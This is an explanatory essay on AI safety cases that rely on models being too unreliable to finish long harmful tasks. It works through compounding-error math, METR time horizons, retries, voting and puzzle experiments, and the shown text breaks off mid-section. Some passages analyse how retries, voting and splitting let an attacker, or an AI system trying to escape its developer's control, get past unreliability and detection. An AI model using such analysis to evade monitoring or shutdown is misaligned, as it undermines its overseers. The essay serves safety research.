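# Safety arguments that rely on AI unreliability, and how they expire

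## What a safety argument from inability claims

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because it could not cause a certain harm even if the system, or a person using it, tried. Some inability arguments rest on a missing skill, such as the chemistry needed to design a poison. In an unreliability argument, the model may have every skill the harm requires but makes too many mistakes to carry it out. For example, a serious attack on a computer network takes many steps, and a model that gets some of them wrong will rarely complete it. Such an argument can be sound when a company releases a model and unsound some months later, because the error rate it depends on can fall.

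### Safety cases

Inability arguments usually form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough, for example a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The arguments are claims that together imply that the system meets the objective, and the evidence, such as test results, supports those claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the system and for how long. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

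Safety cases developed in British heavy industry. Every nuclear plant needs a licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. That disaster and another at Seveso in Italy two years later led to British regulations in 1984 that made manufacturers assess their major hazards in writing. The practice spread to offshore oil and gas after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988.

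Specialists in this older tradition doubt that AI developers have borrowed enough from it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases tend to show only that the developer found nothing wrong with a finished system. They write that aerospace systems are safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". This objection applies strongly to arguments that rely on unreliability. The makers of an aircraft engine designed its safety margin and want to keep it, whereas nobody designs a model to lose track of what it is doing halfway through a long task, and its developer is working to stop that from happening.

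### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds and explains them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk, so the diamond is safe wherever it is. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. For AI, control means that restrictions such as monitoring or isolation keep a system from causing a harm it could otherwise cause. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond but does not steal. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the word of a credible adviser, as when the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety or one AI system vouches for another.

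An inability argument in this strict sense has to hold without any restrictions on the model, even if the developer publishes it for anyone to download. But it needs no assumptions about the model's motives or the quality of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues rate arguments from tests of dangerous abilities as strong in practicality and in the confidence they can give, but weak in scalability, meaning how far the arguments extend to more capable systems. They reason that a system that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy could probably also do some of the dangerous things, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet. They expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness.

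To build an inability argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways in which a user or the system might cause the harm. Trying these out would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for steps of the harmful task. To test whether a system could survive on the internet without human help, for example, Clymer and colleagues suggest asking it to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Testers then try to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, a process called elicitation. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it needs stronger safeguards or a new argument.

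*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that anyone who uses such tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, usually without writing it down. It adds that confidence in the argument should shrink as scores approach a threshold, because it becomes less certain that the tests capture the real danger and that the threshold is in the right place.

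### Missing skills and accumulated errors

A developer who reports that a model "cannot" carry out a cyberattack may mean that the model lacks a skill the attack requires, or that it has the skills but cannot use enough of them in sequence without error. People often conflate these two claims, which need different evidence and fail in different ways.

There is a fair amount of evidence that models fail at long tasks for reasons other than missing skills. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, agents (models that act through tools over many steps) often seemed to have more trouble "stringing together longer sequences of actions" than with single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates knowledge, planning and execution. For example, an agent that books a flight has to know how to check timings and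 baggage rules, plan the order of the checks, and carry them out for every flight on the list. The paper argues that even with perfect knowledge and plans, models would still make mistakes in execution if the list were long enough. Similarly, in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the agents could click and write code but failed because they forgot information from early in the task or acted on a screen that had since changed.

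A missing skill stays missing until somebody trains it into the model or a human expert supplies it, but an error rate can fall gradually without any new skill, through better note-keeping or an extra round of checking. Short questions can reveal a missing skill, but only long tasks test the unreliability argument, which could still hold for a model that answered every short question correctly.

However, failure on a long task does not by itself show why a model failed. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, an essay informed by its writer's experience at METR, lists random slips as one possible explanation. It also suggests that long tasks may require more judgment, narrower expertise, or better management of time and resources. The writer doubts that missing expertise explains much of the failure on METR's own tests but thinks it may explain a good deal elsewhere. If so, some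 apparent evidence of unreliability is really evidence of missing expertise, which one good source of advice could supply.

METR's main measurement, the time horizon, shows the same mixture of unreliability and inability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. It measures task difficulty, and the model may finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The mixed results look like unreliability, and the consistent failures look more like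 inability. But METR runs each task only six times, and an agent that succeeds one time in ten would fail all six runs about 53% of the time.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the unreliability argument runs as follows.

1. The harm needs a long chain of steps.
2. The model can fail at each step.
3. Failures are seldom repaired, by the model or by anyone helping it.
4. Repeated attempts do not rescue the attacker or the system.
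5. None of this will change during the deployment window, the period for which the safety case claims to hold.

If all five hold, the model will rarely complete the harm while the safety case is in force. That conclusion no longer follows if any one of them fails, however well the developer has supported the other four.

The length of the chain depends on how much of the work the model does. Clymer and colleagues list, among possible catastrophes, a terrorist who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions and an AI system that keeps itself running on the internet until it has gathered substantial funds. In the chatbot case, a person does the long work and the model supplies answers, so its tendency to get lost over hundreds of steps offers little protection. The unreliability argument applies far better to the self-sustaining system. Tests of dangerous tasks can help check this premise by showing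 how many stages an attack has and which of them a person could take over.

A model can fail at any step of a task, but it is harder to know how often it does and whether success on the steps predicts success on the whole task. Controlled experiments on long chains of steps measure how often models fail, and the theory of compounding error converts per-step accuracy into a probability of finishing. The steps of real tasks also depend on one another. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot's grip that is good enough to fetch a bottle but wrong for pouring from it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that agents that get most tool calls right still frequently fail the whole task. Both findings support the unreliability argument because they suggest that high scores on separate steps overstate what a model can finish.

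The evidence conflicts on how well agents recover from their own errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* proposes that agents can rarely detect an early error and go back, so the chance of a clean run drops faster with length than a constant risk of error would predict. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents sometimes noticed a problem and carried on with the same plan. Yet *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* reports that the failure rate fitted to agents' runs falls as the task goes on. An agent that has survived the early steps would then be more likely to finish than a constant risk implies. Controlled experiments can help settle this for a model working alone, but observing real use is the better guide for a model working with a person, since the user may spot and correct mistakes that the model could not.

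An AI system that is too unreliable to be useful can still be dangerous when someone can use it for repeated attempts. An assistant that books family holidays, with flights, a hotel and a hire car on matching dates, might get the whole booking right one time in twenty. No family would keep it, because somebody would have to find the mistake and pay to undo it the other nineteen times. But if a fraudster used the same assistant to claim refunds on two hundred strangers' bookings, and it succeeded at the same rate, about ten claims would go through and the other hundred and ninety would cost the fraudster almost nothing.

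In the robot study, the system succeeded at least once on 88 tasks but in all ten trials on only 11. The lower figure is more useful to a customer choosing a household robot, but anyone worried about what the robot might occasionally manage to do would look at the higher one. For the same reason, a 50% time horizon can understate the danger. On METR's fitted curves, success falls as tasks get longer, so the tasks a model finishes one time in twenty are longer than those it finishes half the time.

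Retrying does not help with a task that the model fails every time for the same reason, and it helps much less when a failed attempt raises an alarm or uses up something scarce. A developer who relies on the premise about repeated attempts therefore has to show that one of these limits applies to the harm in question. Tests that allow many attempts can show how quickly the chance of success grows, and observing real use can show whether attackers keep trying.

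The premise that nothing will change is the one that expires. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways it can fail even if no new model is released. A system may learn during use, someone may train it further, or outsiders may write better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work). Trends in time horizons are evidence of how soon such a premise will fail, and developers' own records show how long earlier claims of this kind lasted.

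The unreliability argument depends on how often models fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" in a different sense, for properties such as consistency and predictability, which it measures separately from success at the task. A companion post, *New Paper*, explains that accuracy concerns how often agents fail, and reliability how they fail. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that 24 months of model development brought only small gains in agents' reliability while their accuracy climbed steadily. This may seem to support the premise, but slow progress in the Princeton sense is compatible with a rapid rise in the number of long tasks that models finish.

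Official statements of inability tend to describe the present without saying how long the inability will last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda from August, says that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control" but that evidence of the relevant abilities is growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from February, stated that agents could not yet plan and book travel because failure rates increase on longer tasks. In May, METR posted a notice that its software tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The notice does not refute the statement about travel, since METR expects time horizons to vary widely between domains, but it does show how soon a test of long tasks can reach its limit. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving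 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update for the last quarter of the year, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer who promises that a model will stay too unreliable throughout a deployment window therefore has to forecast abilities that are changing and becoming harder to measure.

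## Theory: how errors add up over a long task

The unreliability argument relies on a simple probability calculation. Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, its per-step accuracy. Suppose also that one wrong step ruins the task and that errors at different steps are independent. The model then gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, and all n with probability p^n. Since p is less than 1, p^n shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer.

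A model with 99% per-step accuracy finishes a ten-step task about 90% of the time. Its chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps and to 1% after about 458. With 99.9% accuracy, the 50% point comes after about 693 steps. For per-step accuracy p, the 50% point is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate when the error rate is small.

### The case against language models

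Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the formula famous by using it against language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each on the ones before it. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun drew every possible sequence of tokens as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each token has some probability e of taking the answer out of the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

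LeCun conceded in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that independent errors are "a very strong assumption". But the argument doesn't need independence. If, at every point in a so far correct answer, the chance that the next token is fatal is at least e, and no later token can undo a fatal one, then the chance that an n-token answer is correct is at most (1 − e)^n, however the errors cluster.

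LeCun argued in the same interview that better training would not reduce e to zero. He said developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining questions are too varied to cover, and the model can go badly wrong on them. In September 2025 he repeated his claim that these models are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

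The weak point is the assumption that a single wrong token makes the whole task fail. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, then under the formula at most about seven tokens in a million can be fatal errors. Models make small mistakes far more often than that, so most of those mistakes can't be fatal.

Robotics researchers had met the same problem years earlier in imitation learning, where a system learns a skill by copying an expert's recorded actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than the Tε one might expect. For example, a car trained to copy a careful driver has data from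 little except the middle of the lane, so it has no examples to follow once it drifts towards the verge.

In the derivation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), a learner with an error rate of ε per step makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and in the worst case it stays lost for every remaining step. For a 100-step task and an error rate of 0.1%, this averages about 4.9 lost steps, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only one step.

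Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the learner acts for itself, an expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those labels too. The expected total error then grows in proportion to T, if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

Later work found that length matters less than the T² result suggests, even without an expert on hand. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the number of demonstrations a learner needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. The proof covers learners that use the training objective common for language models, and it assumes that the total reward has a fixed ceiling and that the set of behaviours the learner chooses from is not too varied and includes the expert's own. If the set doesn't include the expert's behaviour, a learner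 could still avoid the growth in principle, but *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) identifies a limit to how much of it any efficient training method can remove. Errors therefore need not compound simply because a task is long, and how much they do depends on the training and on whether the situation allows recovery.

LeCun's slides cite *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, which all require combining many small operations. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. The models usually managed single operations but failed to combine them, and early errors spread into later results.

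Dziri and colleagues then proved two results about any system of this kind. In the first, a task needs n separate calculations to be right, and the chance of success falls exponentially as n grows, towards the small chance that wrong intermediate results happen to give the right answer. In the second, each step uses the result of the previous one, and a chain that has gone wrong has some chance c of returning to the right value. They assumed c is tiny, since a wrong input rarely leads to the right output by luck, and concluded that the chance of success on long chains is close to zero.

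### The half-life model

Counting steps is awkward for real work because people don't agree on what a step is. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, avoided this problem by measuring tasks in human working time, as METR does. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Under this model, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, as the number of surviving atoms does in radioactive decay, and METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. The predicted success rate for an hour's work is the same whether the work is described as six ten-minute tasks or sixty one-minute tasks.

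If h is the half-life, an agent completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). Doubling the length squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also converts one time horizon into another. The horizon at success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times the half-life, which is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about 1/69. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From this, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to the 15 minutes METR measured, and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds.

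Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that the agent must all get right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Both claims would support the unreliability argument.

### How a small gain in accuracy ends the argument

Long tasks are likely to fail under this formula, but a small improvement in per-step accuracy greatly increases the length of task a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts errors by nine tenths, so the model can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

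| Per-step accuracy | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 45 | 138 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 | 95% |

If an attack takes 500 steps, a developer could reasonably argue that the model in the first row can't carry it out. The developer couldn't argue this about the model in the third row, even though the two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

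On a task of fixed length, halving the error rate raises the chance of success to its square root. Successive halvings raise a 1% chance to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. Ord points out that if the error rate halves every seven months, time horizons double every seven months, which was the pace METR had reported. At that pace, the chance of success on a task rises from 1% to more than 50% within 21 months.

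A much smaller starting chance of success adds little extra time. One in a million becomes one in a thousand after a single halving, then 3%, 18% and 42%, all within 28 months. Tests would give little warning. Twenty trial runs would almost certainly all fail at the first two success rates, and at 3% they would still all fail about half the time. A developer relying on those runs could see only failures until roughly a year before the model began to succeed nearly half the time.

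### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that errors are independent, the error rate is constant, nobody repairs an error, and only one path leads to success. Real agents break all of these assumptions, mostly in ways that make long tasks easier than p^n predicts.

Errors are not independent if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model has 99.9% per-step accuracy on half its tasks and 97% on the other half. Its average accuracy is 98.45%, so p^n gives a 21% chance of finishing 100 steps. The true figure is 48%, because the model finishes 90% of the easier tasks and 5% of the harder ones. When difficulty varies in this way, the true success rate is always at least as high as the average accuracy implies. An attacker who can choose among targets will also look for the easy ones.

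In the other direction, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found that two open models did the same opening steps less accurately when those steps were part of a longer task. Accuracy measured on short tests may therefore be too high to use as p in the formula.

The error rate may also vary from step to step. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that an answer depends on a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, and that models get the rest right almost every time because grammar and context determine them. If a long document has 20 key tokens and the model gets each right 99% of the time, the model succeeds about 82% of the time, whatever the document's length.

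This prevents exponential decay in long answers only if the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, but the measurements they cite put key tokens at a roughly stable 5% to 10% of the text. If the share were fixed, a text twice as long would contain twice as many key decisions, and success would still fall exponentially, only more slowly. They acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to data. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents and found that exponential decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until some critical length and then dropped.

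The error rate may also fall as a task proceeds. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, Ord dropped his assumption of a constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. That curve has one extra number, k, which equals 1 if the risk of failure is constant and is below 1 if the risk declines. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The constant rate had already looked doubtful because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant rate would make them about three times shorter.

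If the failure rate declines over a task, agents are worse at short tasks than the half-life model implies and better at very long ones. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, so very reliable work is further off than the half-life model suggests. Safety arguments, however, depend on agents failing at very long tasks. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant rate gives a 0.1% chance of success, and the Weibull curve gives 6%. The type of curve METR uses gives 9% if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Hamilton found that METR's type fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord thinks the data are not enough to decide between them. A developer who relied on the half-life model could therefore underestimate the chance of success by a factor of sixty or more on the tasks the safety case concerns.

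Zhao shows that METR's curves are consistent with two explanations. An agent may become less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Or each task may have its own constant failure rate, and the curve takes the same shape because the hard tasks drop out early and the longest successes come from the easy ones. Ord raised the second possibility in a footnote to the original paper. For a safety case, the two explanations differ in practice mainly in what a second attempt achieves. Under either, the half-life model understates success on very long tasks.

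The possibility of recovery is the strongest objection to the formula. In the second result of Dziri and colleagues, a chain is correct after a step if it was correct before and no error occurred, or if it was wrong and recovered. If s is the chance that the chain is correct before the step, ε the chance of an error, and c the chance that a wrong chain recovers, the chance that it is correct afterwards is (1 − ε)s + c(1 − s). Over many steps this settles at c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues meant c as the chance of recovering by luck, but the same equation describes an agent that checks and repairs its earlier work. With a 1% error rate and a 20% chance per step of fixing an earlier error, the agent's work is correct about 95% of the time, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million.

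LeCun's critics have pressed this point. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes systems that have a verifier, a program or model that checks the work. The post argues that if such systems can recover from errors, the argument is false "as a model of the system we actually run".

Even an imperfect check has a large effect. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong steps and the agent redoes each step until it passes. A 1% error rate then falls to about 0.1%, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to nearly 690. Software is well suited to such checks because a crash makes a fault visible, whereas a false assumption about how a target's staff will behave may show up only at the end of the task, if at all.

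Checks also determine whether it helps to split a task up. At 99% accuracy per step, a 500-step task succeeds 0.7% of the time, so a person who had to restart the whole task after each failure would need about 152 attempts on average, or some 76,000 steps. If the task is split into ten stages of 50 steps, with a reliable check after each, each stage has about a 60% chance of success. The agent then repeats only the failed stages and needs about 830 steps on average. Without the checks, splitting doesn't help, because the chance that all ten stages succeed is still 0.7%.

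Splitting a task among several agents could even make it more likely to fail. *On economics of ASI agents*, a forum post, argues that if the failure rate declines during a task, each new agent starts again at the beginning, where the rate is highest. With k at 0.6, splitting a task among ten agents working in turn would cut a 50% chance of success to about 18%. But this assumes that the failure rate declines within each task, which METR's curves do not prove, and it ignores any checking between agents.

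Voting can reduce errors when no check exists. Three independent runs take the same step and the majority decides. If each is wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong only 0.03% of the time, so the chance of finishing without an error stays above 50% for about 2,300 steps. This works only if the runs fail in different ways. Arbuzov and colleagues report that voting raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, because slips in reasoning vary from run to run. Voting does little for missing knowledge, since every run then tends to make the same mistake. It can therefore defeat a safety argument based on unreliability, but not one based on a missing skill.

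Finally, many harmful tasks can be completed by more than one route. Dziri and colleagues note that their result for chains assumes a single valid line of reasoning, which is a suitable assumption for multiplication. But an intruder can use any weakness that opens the network. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 41% chance that at least one works.

### Retries

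The same calculation applies to an attacker who tries one route repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. (This k is unrelated to the Weibull curve.) An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. As a rule of thumb, reaching 95% takes about 3/q attempts.

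Retrying does not make every long task feasible. At 99% per-step accuracy, a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, and an attacker would need about 69,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success. The forum post *Agent economics* argues that, under the half-life model, the cost of each success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of human labour grows only in proportion to it. A task's length can therefore protect against an attacker with a limited budget, but at 99.9% per-step accuracy the same 1,000-step task needs only seven attempts for a 95% chance of success.

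The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A second attempt at the same task therefore adds less to the chance of success than the formula suggests. If a 1% success rate means that attacks always work on one target in a hundred and never work on the others, 300 attempts on a single target are no better than one. But an attacker who tries 300 different targets still has a 95% chance of finding one where the attack works.

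Being able to try many times with little effort doesn't help an attacker much unless success is easy to recognise. Someone trying stolen passwords knows at once when one works, but someone with 300 model-written recipes for a chemical, one of them correct, has to find the right one by experiment, and the experiments may be slow, expensive and dangerous.

Unreliability protects best when a failed attempt can stop the attacker from trying again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failure has a probability d of being noticed, in which case the attacker is permanently shut out. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then q / (q + (1 − q)d), even with unlimited time to keep trying. With q at 1%, this is 50% if defenders notice one failure in a hundred, 9% if they notice one in ten and 2% if they notice half. If they notice every failure, the chance is just q. This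 might be true of an AI system trying to escape its developer's control, if the developer would detect a failed attempt and switch the system off.

A developer who relies on such alarms has added a control argument to the unreliability argument, so the safety case has to show that the alarms work. It also has to show that the attacker cannot return under another name, since an attacker who could would lose little by being shut out. Once anyone can download the model, the developer can no longer watch for failed attempts, and only the targets' own alarms remain.

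## Controlled experiments on long chains of steps

The formula for compounding errors takes per-step accuracy as given. To test whether that accuracy holds up over a long task, researchers build tasks whose steps are about equally hard and vary only the number of steps. A model that can do one step has every skill the whole task requires, so its later failures are not due to a missing skill.

### Carrying out a ready-made plan

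Akshit Sinha and colleagues ran the simplest of these experiments for *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model was given the knowledge in the list and the plan in the incoming words, so it only had to execute the steps.

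The team tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first sum right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take about 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake than smaller ones did, even when both started with near-perfect accuracy.

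Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to whatever total it already had, so the decline was not just old errors carried forward. The growing conversation might make each turn harder, or the model's earlier mistakes, still visible in the conversation, might make new ones more likely. To separate these two possible causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

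Both causes were real. Even with a flawless history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The team calls this second effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

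Self-conditioning makes long tasks even harder than the formula predicts, because one error raises the risk of the next. But it disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team suggests that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may make it less likely to continue the pattern of its earlier answers. Another possible explanation is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh.

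Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured how many words they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get beyond six. Among models that reasoned, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

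The team also tried simpler remedies. Telling models to recheck their total each turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, because the latest running total contains everything the next step needs from earlier turns. This would work less well for a network intrusion, where a password found in the first hour may be useful in the tenth.

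### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Some of this work responds to a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable length. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks take at least 255. In Checkers Jumping, two sets of n pieces swap places along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks.

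Every reasoning model tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dropped to nearly zero accuracy once a puzzle passed a certain size. The models also began to reason less as puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their output limits. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, they failed at about the same point even when the prompt included the solution procedure.

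The number of moves alone does not explain these failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle before its first error, but with twelve disks it made an error before move 50. It nearly always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few of the larger river crossing puzzles in training.

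*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the experiment's design. Six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. The reply also argued that models cut long Hanoi answers short because of output limits. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models were right nearly every time, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

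Lawsen was right about the impossible crossings, but output limits explain less than the reply suggests. By the reply's corrected arithmetic, a 12-disk solution fits within 64,000 tokens, yet most models had failed before nine disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached. The model still broke down at around eight disks. Another Tower of Hanoi experiment, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), also found that token limits were not the main constraint.

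However, when the river crossing had a solution, Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat that holds four, which can take 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three, a shorter task that very few sequences of moves can solve.

Lawsen's request for a program matters more for safety arguments than the dispute over scoring. A model that cannot write out 32,767 moves without an error can still write a few lines of code that generate them all. Attackers have no reason to forbid this shortcut, though experimenters can. A developer who argues that an attack takes too many steps should therefore count only the steps that remain after the model has automated what it can.

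### Splitting a task and voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the same puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't trained to reason at length before it answers. Each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. No call contained a long history, so the model had no record of mistakes to imitate.

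The system collected answers for each move until one led every other by three votes. It also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because the team had noticed that these often came from confused reasoning.

If each answer is independently right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree (the worst case for a vote), then voting until one answer leads by k votes picks the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). When p is 99.9% and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so a million-move run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the same model has a 50% chance of completing 693 moves without an error. Meyerson and colleagues show that the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost of running the model rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

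However, the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and each step had one correct answer that the system could compare word for word. Few harmful projects have this structure. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems can be divided so finely, and their early trials of a system that divides a task on its own used multiplication of large numbers.

Sinha and colleagues had tried voting on a Gemma3 model, with little benefit. Every vote came from a model that saw the same conversation, including the same earlier errors, which probably made the votes go wrong together. Meyerson's team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. Even so, a few moves in the full run were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds to settle.

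### Steps a model keeps getting wrong

The method fails in Checkers Jumping because of such moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave the model o4-mini the winning strategy, had it work on one move at a time and used the same voting rule. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle.

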